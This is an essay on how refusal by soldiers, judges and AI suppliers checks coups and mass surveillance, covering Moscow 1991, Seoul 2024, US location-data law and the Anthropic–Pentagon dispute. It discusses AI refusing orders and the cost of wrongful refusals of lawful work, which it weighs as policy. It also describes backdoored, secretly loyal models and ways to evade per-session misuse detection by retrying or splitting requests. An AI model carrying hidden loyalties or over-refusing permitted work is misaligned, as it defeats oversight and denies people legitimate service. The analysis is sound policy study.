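Refusals look braver in the memoirs of the people who refused than in other accounts. According to The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup*, Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroops, later said that he and his deputies had rejected an order on 19 August to arrest Yeltsin, knowing that they could face a military tribunal if the plotters won. Brusstar and Jones are more sceptical in *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995). Grachev had helped to plan the state of emergency, and on 20 August he attended the meeting that prepared the assault. By his own account, he thought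 the assault a "dubious idea" but did not say so. Satter says Grachev spent the coup promising loyalty to both sides.

Brusstar and Jones find that only a few troops went over to Yeltsin. Commanders were willing to move tanks into Moscow but not to use them against the people there. An officer who didn't know who would win had reason to promise loyalty to both sides, which left the plotters unsure which of their orders anyone would carry out.

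### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on the evening of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly end martial law, so Yoon's success depended on stopping its members from meeting. Staff barricaded the doors. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) recounts that an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked, "Aren't you ashamed of yourself?", and the soldier backed away. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members who had got inside voted to end martial law.

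Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to have the doors broken down and the people inside brought out. Kwak did not do so. Yoon denied giving such an order, but the Constitutional Court found against him when it removed him from office in April 2025. The court said the vote was quick because citizens resisted and soldiers and police did their duties half-heartedly.

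Half-hearted soldiers were enough because the Assembly needed only a few hours. The law also served as the kind of focal point Weingast describes, because everyone involved knew from it what would end the emergency. Leipzig's police and the Alpha unit had no comparable rule to go by.

### When forces obey

Refusal has often failed. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him, and a court martial sent him to prison. Other officers led the same army into the city, where it did much of the killing on the night of 3 June. The Alpha unit had obeyed in Vilnius. In October 1993 the Russian army, by then under Defence Minister Grachev, fired tank shells into the White House on Yeltsin's orders to defeat a rebellious parliament.

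Xu's superiors had to replace only one man, whereas the authorities in Leipzig would have had to replace half the members of several militia units in one evening.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the best-known attempt to count such cases, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Large nonviolent campaigns were good at prompting defections, partly because soldiers had friends and relatives in the crowd.

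The link between defection and success is hard to interpret, because officers desert a government they expect to fall. In the invented example, an officer refuses once the government's chance of survival drops below some threshold, so refusals would correlate with the government's defeat even if they had no effect. Leipzig's half-empty militia units are better evidence that defections matter, since the men stayed away before anyone knew how the evening would end.

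Later work has also qualified the main figures. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed in 2018 that many movements counted as nonviolent had included riots, stone-throwing or arson. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Governments may have learned to keep their forces loyal, for instance by using troops from another region or ethnic group.

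### Fewer people who can object

All these cases depended on a government needing many people in one place at one time. Tokson argues that AI policing reduces that number. A commander with automated patrols and cameras needs to win over fewer officers to control a city, and in the extreme case none. The machines also won't feel shame when someone grabs their weapon or talk to a journalist afterwards.

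Replacing people with machines could make leaks much less likely. Suppose an illegal operation takes 100 people, each with a 2 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one does. If machines replace all but five of them, the chance falls below 10 percent. The commander would also have picked those five himself, so 2 percent may be too high for them.

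The robots that American police forces owned when Tokson wrote were far from able to replace officers. They included robot dogs that could open doors and a 400-pound cone-shaped robot with cameras and 16 microphones. China's patrol robots are closer, since they can recognise a wanted person and follow them until officers arrive. An officer still has to make the arrest, but never has to decide whom to look for.

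Tokson proposes keeping a human operator in direct control of lethal force in most situations. This would preserve someone who can refuse, but only one person, probably watching a screen in a distant room, where a crowd can't appeal to their conscience as the spokeswoman in Seoul did.

### How AI could make a coup possible with few people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this argument from policing to the seizure of a whole state. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three ways such AI could let one person or a small group take power.

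The simplest is open loyalty to a leader. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict, so in some situations they will carry out an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the government buys the robots, because leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient staff.

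An executive at an AI company might also have its systems train the next generation to serve him secretly, and that generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached software the army used. Researchers have already trained models that behave well until a particular signal appears. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and inserting it into a major system would have taken technical work that colleagues were likely to notice. The report warns that AI could take over that work, so no colleagues would be involved who might discover the deception.

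The remaining danger is that a few officials or executives might have far stronger AI than anyone else, perhaps because they had restricted access to it for good security reasons. They could use it to hack an army's machines, design weapons in secret or plan how to dismantle the courts while appearing to act legally. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

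Of the three, open loyalty seems the most likely to matter soon, since it needs no hidden technique and no great lead over rivals. But it requires armies or ministries to hand over a large share of their work, and generals have their own reasons to object to machines that answer only to the president. Secret loyalty depends on whether it is easier to hide or to detect, which nobody knows.

A coup used to need the agreement of many people, and Forethought's proposals mostly try to restore that requirement. Under these proposals, no one person would direct enough military AI to seize power, large groups of machines would take orders only with the approval of several officials, and armies would buy from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its machines, and a coup needs the machines of two out of three suppliers. If the risks are independent,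 the chance that at least two suppliers have hidden loyalties is 2.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for an army with a single supplier. If all three wrote their software with the same company's AI, the chance could rise back to 10 percent.

The report also suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. A ruler would then still depend on people who might refuse, as those who stayed at home in Leipzig did. But he could try to evade the ban by calling the protesters foreign agents, and a ban is easiest to repeal in the sort of emergency it was meant for.

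### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If machines replace the people who can refuse, one response is to build machines that refuse too. Anthropic took this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution says that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold the person to account, and whether the action relies on secrecy.

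*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, would base an AI's refusals on the law instead of on a company's own document. It warns of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their employer but not to the law and have no fear of prison. Threatening to punish the employer may not be enough to prevent lawbreaking, especially when the employer is a government. O'Keefe and his colleagues therefore want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, and want the law to require this before such agents do important government work.

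Copies of one AI model tend to decide alike, so in an army of them, unlike an army of human soldiers, probably either nearly all would refuse an order or nearly all would obey it. This could be an advantage, because a ruler couldn't get round a refusal by looking for a more willing copy. But it also means that one mistake in training, or one clever justification for an order, could remove every copy's veto at once.

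Unlike a person, a model may not remember what it has already been asked to do. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of requests to compile a list of protesters to arrest. If each attempt is independent, a ministry that tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting its list. A human clerk asked for the hundredth time would know that something was wrong. The ministry could also split the job into harmless-looking parts, asking one copy of the model to match faces, another to find addresses and a third to plan routes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recognise that misuse may be invisible within a single session. They recommend that companies log requests and review them for patterns, and that AI systems alert independent bodies if somebody asks for help with a coup. An AI system could then act somewhat like a whistleblower, but only if those bodies were still independent.

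### Who decides what the machine refuses

The people who train a model choose what it will refuse to do, and they can train another that complies. If a model refused a government's orders, the government could demand a version without that refusal, use a model whose weights anyone can download, or change supplier. Xu Qinxian's army went into Beijing without him, and software is easier to replace than a general. Companies that decline to supply a government can also be replaced.

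Replacing machines that refuse orders takes time, and even a short delay can stop a coup. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, he needed obedience between about eleven at night and one in the morning. If he had sent machines to the National Assembly and they had refused, he could not have retrained and tested new ones before the vote to lift martial law. Refusal by machines is therefore more useful against a sudden coup than against a government with years to choose its suppliers. Requiring several people to agree before the refusal could be removed would help further, since one of them might reveal the plan.

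Tying refusal to law raises a different problem, because repression is often legal. The Leipzig march had no permit, and Straßenburg called it unlawful in a report that night, so a machine that followed East German law might have dispersed it. O'Keefe and his colleagues can reply that a ruler who must pass a law before he can repress has to act publicly and get past anyone who can still veto the law. That helps somewhat in a country with a working parliament, but very little where the ruler writes the laws. Anthropic's test of legitimacy could catch some unjust laws that a purely legal test would miss, but it lets a private company define legitimacy.

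Even under good law, it may be impossible to tell in time whether an order is legal. Forethought asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis where different authorities disagree about what is legal. In Seoul, the president could constitutionally declare martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency. A machine outside the Assembly at midnight would have had to judge whether such an emergency existed, relying largely on information from the defence ministry. A rule against stopping legislators from meeting would have been easier to apply than a general instruction to obey the law, because it wouldn't have depended on whether the emergency was real.

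Machines that mistakenly refuse lawful orders could make refusal unpopular. If one order in 10,000 is unlawful and a machine wrongly refuses 1 percent of lawful ones, it will turn down about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one it stops. An army that loses a battle because of such mistakes will ask for machines that refuse less often. Commanders will tolerate wrongful refusals only if they are very rare, which favours giving machines a short list of forbidden acts over broad discretion.

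A machine that can override people is also dangerous, because it might wrongly conclude that an elected government was illegitimate, or somebody might deceive it into thinking so. The danger is smaller if the machine is only allowed to decline to take part. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this approach, allowing Claude to act as a conscientious objector but not to lie, sabotage its work or resist being shut down. The soldiers in Seoul likewise only declined to take part, and didn't arrest the president.

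Under this limit, someone can always switch off a machine that refuses an order. Davidson and his colleagues propose emergency off-switches for autonomous weapons, hard-coded so that they don't depend on the AI's judgment. People could use them to stop a coup by the machines, but whoever holds the switches could also disable machines that refuse to join a coup. Dividing control of the switches among several institutions would reduce that risk without making the machines impossible to stop.

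### Whether rule with AI staff could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines how long a regime staffed by AI could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that AGI would make possible institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. It lists what has brought down governments in the past and considers whether each cause would still apply.

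A ruler's death can change a regime because the next leader may have other ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems do not age, and a regime could store copies of them in many places. A ruler could leave behind a system trained on his views in such detail that it could apply them to questions he never considered. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, since most lose power in other ways first.

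Regimes more often end through revolt by insiders, and the paper divides rebellions by whether they depend on the regime's own supporters. Some succeed because soldiers start them or choose not to stop them. If loyal AI did the soldiers' work, this kind of revolt would disappear. A rebellion that the security forces consistently opposed could still happen, but it would need enough power to defeat them, and the regime could use its machines to watch for anyone gaining that power.

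Loyal AI staff might drift from their original goals as they learned. The paper suggests resetting them regularly, testing them in simulated crises, using an unchanged copy of the original system to settle hard cases, and taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. A regime that still feared drift could halt research and even philosophy, but it would then stagnate.

Removing one cause of collapse has a limited effect on how long a regime lasts, because the other causes remain. Svolik found that insiders' coups removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally. Suppose a regime has a 9 percent chance of falling each year and loyal machines remove two-thirds of that risk. The remaining risk is 3 percent, and the regime can expect to last about 33 years instead of 11. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to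 reduce the yearly risk to about one in 1.4 million, which would mean eliminating almost every other cause of collapse, including foreign states.

The paper's longest forecasts assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, such as a world government. They also assume that developers can reliably give AI the goals they intend, which no one yet knows how to do. If developers can't, the paper predicts a world run by AI with goals nobody chose. It claims only that lasting institutions of this kind are feasible and leaves open whether anyone will build one.

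Human elites would still be in place while such a regime was being set up, and they would know what was coming. A general asked to approve machines that make generals unnecessary has a strong reason to refuse while his approval is still needed. He might instead demand a share of control, and elites would then still quarrel over who may command the machines and who inherits that right. Heirs who each held part of that authority could use the machines loyal to them against one another.

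The same methods could preserve other arrangements. The paper lists democratic decision-making among the goals that an institution could protect for a very long time. Citizens who wanted this would have to decide how much of it later generations could change.

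## Courts, warrants and companies that refuse

A government can court-martial a soldier who refuses an order or retrain a machine designed to refuse one, but it can't do either to judges and private suppliers, because they don't belong to the organisation that gave the order. It can still avoid asking them, or look for a more willing judge or supplier. In 2026 the US Supreme Court decided whether police carry out a search when they obtain a few hours of phone location records. The same year, the US military blacklisted an AI company that would not permit two uses of its model, one of them mass surveillance.

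### What a warrant requires

A warrant is a judge's written permission for a particular search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows one only "upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and requires it to describe the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). A police officer swears to the facts, usually without the suspect knowing. A judge or magistrate with no part in the investigation then decides whether the search is reasonably likely to turn up evidence of a crime.

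Judges can therefore veto a search, but they seldom do. Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley found that judges in Utah approved about 98 percent of electronic warrant applications and took a median of three minutes to review them. The approval rate doesn't prove that the check is useless, since officers may not apply when they know their evidence is thin. But three minutes gives a judge little time to notice that an application covers thousands of innocent people.

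If the police search without a required warrant, a court will usually exclude the evidence from the trial. Courts make an exception for good faith, which mostly covers officers who reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be invalid.

Excluding illegally collected evidence helps only people whom the state prosecutes. If the police illegally collect the names of 30,000 protesters and charge ten of them, those ten can ask a court to throw out the evidence. The other 29,990 can sue, but only if they find out about the collection. Police who want the names only to decide whom to visit before the next march lose nothing if a court excludes them, because they never planned to use them as evidence.

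### Location records after *Chatrie*

For decades, American police could get many business records without a warrant under the third-party doctrine, which holds that people give up their expectation of privacy in information they share with a company. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records and dialled telephone numbers in the 1970s. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply it to records of which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Carpenter* concerned days or months of records. It was therefore unclear whether the ruling covered a few hours of records.

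The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019. The police had footage of a man who seemed to be talking on a phone, but they didn't know who he was. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to search for phones that were in a certain area. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. The police narrowed the list to nine and received two hours of those users' movements, including outside the 150-metre radius. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

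On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that this was a search. Google's Location History had recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 times a day for the mast records in *Carpenter*. It was accurate to within around 20 metres and could estimate which floor of a building someone was on. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. The Court replied that the amount doesn't matter where the Fourth Amendment applies, and that Google had repeatedly pressed users to switch it on. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, seeing no expectation of privacy in the data.

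The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it left the lower courts to rule on probable cause and on whether the warrant was specific enough. Their rulings will matter for searches of crowds. One of the 19 users was the robber, so each had about a 5 percent chance of being him. If somebody in a crowd of 30,000 breaks a window, each person has a one in 30,000 chance of being the culprit. A judge who requires probable cause against every person would refuse both searches, while a judge who asks only whether the records are likely to contain evidence of the crime could allow both.

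In 2024 a federal appeals court held that geofence warrants are "categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The trial judge in Chatrie's case also found the warrant unconstitutional, but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Chatrie could therefore establish a right that protects other people without benefiting from it himself.

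Google announced in 2023 that it would store Location History on users' phones, which leaves it with far less data to hand over. The change protects people even when a judge carelessly approves a warrant, although many other apps also collect locations.

### Licence plates and records the police already hold

*Carpenter* expressly does not cover ordinary security cameras, so American police can generally film a street or a protest without a warrant. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search recordings from a whole network of cameras.

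In Oklahoma, a Tulsa County deputy followed a Mazda because it had California plates. He looked it up in Flock's network of plate readers and got more than 50 records of its movements over a month. When the driver, Melisa Kyle, refused to let him search the car, he held her until a police dog arrived. Prosecutors later charged her with a drug offence. Judge Sara Hill ruled on 1 October that the warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional, as Constantin (2026) reports in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*. She called the network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence gathered after the search began.

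Nearly every other court to consider the question has reached the opposite conclusion, including three other federal courts in Oklahoma, and Hill's ruling doesn't bind any of them. Around the time of that ruling, a California trial court dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network of almost 500 cameras. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, call the dismissal wrong and promise an appeal, but their organisation represents the groups that sued.

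Courts that allow these searches rely on a 1983 case, *United States v. Knotts*, in which police used a hidden radio beeper to follow a car. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in movements that anybody could see. A plate reader also records only what a passer-by could see, and far less than a phone does. At 720 readings a day, Location History would have produced about 21,600 records in a month, over 400 times as many as Flock had on Kyle.

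On the other hand, the police in *Knotts* had to choose a suspect and follow him. Flock photographs everybody, so an officer can pick a driver today and look up where they were last month. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* treated this ability to look back as a reason to require a warrant. *Chatrie* also makes it harder to argue that 50 records are too few to matter, but only if a court accepts that movements on public roads deserve any protection.

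Even if Hill's view prevails, the cameras will keep recording. A warrant requirement would protect the records of a protester's past journeys only as long as police obeyed it, and a government that stopped obeying it could use the records already collected.

### Buying what a warrant would cover

A government agency that can't demand records may be able to buy them. Phone apps send users' locations to advertisers, and data brokers collect and resell the data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for this.

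*Chatrie* weakens that position without settling it. If people do not give up their privacy by using a phone normally, it seems odd that they should give it up because the company sells the records instead of waiting for a court order. But a government lawyer can point out that nobody compels a broker to sell, and that an advertiser could legally buy the same data. Google could have challenged the warrant it received, but buying data removes that check because the broker wants the sale.

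In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it. Each chamber has a veto over new law, so the practice continues.

Bought data becomes more dangerous when it is easier to analyze. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. For example, a model could search a year of a city's location data for everyone who regularly visits a union office.

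### Section 702 and a ruling nobody outside may read

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies make American technology companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approves the programme's general rules once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. The collected data also includes messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can often search it for an American's name without a warrant.

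In a 2022 ruling that the government released in May 2023, the court described how agents had used that power to search the data for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020 and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A federal judge in Brooklyn later decided in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that searching the data for an American generally requires a warrant, but she did not exclude the evidence, again because of good faith.

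In April 2024 Congress extended the law for two years, and it was weighing another renewal in November 2026. The court had renewed the programme on 17 March, so officials can compel companies to help until March 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. A senator says the judges "found major compliance problems", but the public can't check this because the government has not released the ruling.

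The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says the 180-day deadline for releasing the ruling passed on 13 September. EPIC requested the ruling on 7 October, and the intelligence director's office agreed to fast-track the request but then stopped replying. EPIC sued on 24 November. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to conceal it. Officials may have sound reasons to black out parts of a ruling that describes spying methods, but Congress set the deadline knowing that such rulings contain secrets.

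Secrecy also keeps people from challenging surveillance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to people it was likely to target. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to, and only the government knew whom it was monitoring. Prosecutors must tell defendants when they use evidence derived from the programme, so someone charged with a crime may get a chance to challenge it, but a protester whom agents look up and never charge gets no such chance.

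### AI queries and the meaning of a search

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system which people in Chicago are most likely to organise the next march. The system combines bought phone location data, licence plate records and public posts to create a new list of 50 names. The government may not have needed a warrant for any of those records.

US search law mostly regulates how the government gets information, and places far fewer limits on what the government then infers from it. Section 702 does have rules for searching data the government already holds, but they were written for people typing in search terms, and they define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications. If an analyst asks an AI a question that names nobody, it is unclear whether the restrictions on searching for Americans would apply, even though the answer might name 50 of them. An AI agent could also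 run a thousand searches to answer one question. If a supervisor must approve each search for an American, it is unclear whether the agent would need one approval or a thousand. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models in this work erodes the rules meant to protect Americans' civil liberties.

Courts could require the government to get a warrant before inferring anything that it would need a warrant to find out directly. *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) provides some precedent. Police in the street measured the heat coming from a house and inferred that the owner was growing marijuana under lamps. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search, although nobody had looked inside.

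A general rule of this kind would be hard to apply because detectives have always drawn conclusions from records they hold lawfully, and a judge could not approve every one. A narrower rule might require a warrant only when software examines records of many people who are not under suspicion. That would cover the analyst's question and leave a detective free to study one suspect's file.

### Bans and exceptions in Europe

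Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids police to identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric features, with three exceptions. Police may do so to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

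A country must pass its own law before its police can use any exception, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the application fails, they must stop and delete the data. Article 5 also bans using biometric data to infer an individual's political opinions, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage.

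A system like the one in Delhi, which scanned everyone at a protest for people with police records, would be hard to justify under these rules. But governments could still use the exceptions to install the cameras, and a later government could add names to a list meant for kidnapped children. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for national security.

The EU AI Act's ban on real-time identification doesn't cover police who film a protest and use software to identify people in the recording afterwards. The Act treats that software as high-risk and generally requires police to seek approval within 48 hours. Those rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

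Such limits work only if the government obeys courts. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of this on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. He believed the police had used facial recognition but had no direct proof, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use or tell him about it.

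The European Court of Human Rights required less proof of surveillance than the Supreme Court had in *Clapper*. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it accepted that the police had used facial recognition, partly because the government had not otherwise explained how they found Glukhin so quickly. It held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

By then Russia had been out of the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, for more than a year, and had passed a law in June 2022 barring enforcement of the court's newer judgments. The ruling still bound Russia under international law because the events took place while it was a member, but the court could not make it comply. People in Moscow, where the cameras were, therefore gained almost nothing from the ruling, though judges in the 46 remaining member states can use it as a precedent.

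### The two uses Anthropic refused

An AI supplier can forbid by contract uses that the law permits. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight.

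That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, the company believed AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address".

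The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the disagreement was mainly about who could rule those uses out. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

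Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and banned military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. A formal letter on 4 March designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. That morning, the official negotiating with Amodei had emailed him new contract wording and written, "I think we are very close here."

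### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal trial court in San Francisco heard the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's orders and to a designation under a 2010 provision. A challenge under the other law, a 2018 supply chain security act, had to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

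| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge suspends the measures | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Judgment | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | The government punished criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term and a security risk |
| Effect | Strikes down the 2010-law designation and the wider boycott | Keeps Claude out of military systems |

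Lin, who had also issued the March injunction, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair hearing. Once the military has a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it, although the Pentagon had claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. The limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that officials were still discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos.

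The D.C. Circuit judges put more weight on how Claude behaves. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that they found restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk to national security. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority wrote that it was up to the president and the defence secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

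Differences between the two laws may explain part of the conflict. The 2010 provision concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", an odd word for a company whose products the military has cleared for secret work, while the 2018 law refers to "any person". At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also stressed how unpredictable AI is, with Rao calling it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI supplier whose terms it disliked.

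Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's judgment too, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to use another company. Lin wrote that it could use "the AI vendor of its choice" and objected only to punishing Anthropic. By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors and had until 29 September to remove the rest, MeriTalk reported. A complete victory in court would protect Anthropic's other business and its right to speak, but it would not stop the military from using another company's AI for surveillance.

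### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its published terms allowed "all lawful purposes" and listed laws and policies that the military would follow. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March against intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through bought personal data. This comes close to one of Anthropic's limits, although a system that monitors Americans while looking for foreigners might not do so "intentionally". Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was describing a competitor that had just replaced his company.

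Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard in February. Google's agreement, as The Information described it in April, allows any lawful government purpose. It reportedly says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

If these accounts are right, the Pentagon was willing to put similar words in a contract as long as the supplier did not get to decide what they meant. How much such words restrain the military would depend on whether anyone outside it could discover a violation and act on it. A supplier that can't see how the military uses its model would struggle to do either.

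### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The best argument against Anthropic is that it lacks democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse him money, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If every supplier added its own moral limits, a commander would have to remember which programs allowed which missions. People who approve of a company that refuses surveillance might feel differently about one that refuses to help enforce civil rights law.

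Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology the military depends on. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, generally supports the administration, and he filed a brief on its side, but his concern is practical rather than partisan. An army can't plan around a tool that its maker might withhold in the middle of an operation.

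Anthropic's defenders can answer that a contract with fixed limits gives a supplier no such power. A company that rents out a lorry but bans explosives in it does not direct the customer's deliveries. The Pentagon had worked under these two limits since it began using Claude, and Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier. The developer may also know better than its customers where a model fails, so a limit on autonomous weapons can reflect concerns about the model's reliability as well as moral objections.

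One piece of evidence supports the Pentagon's position. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders told the military in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, a company executive could have ended up making a decision about a live operation, much as Hegseth feared. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the offer to consider exceptions would have loosened the limits. Still, a written rule with no exceptions would interfere less with command than one that required the military to ask the company for permission during an operation.

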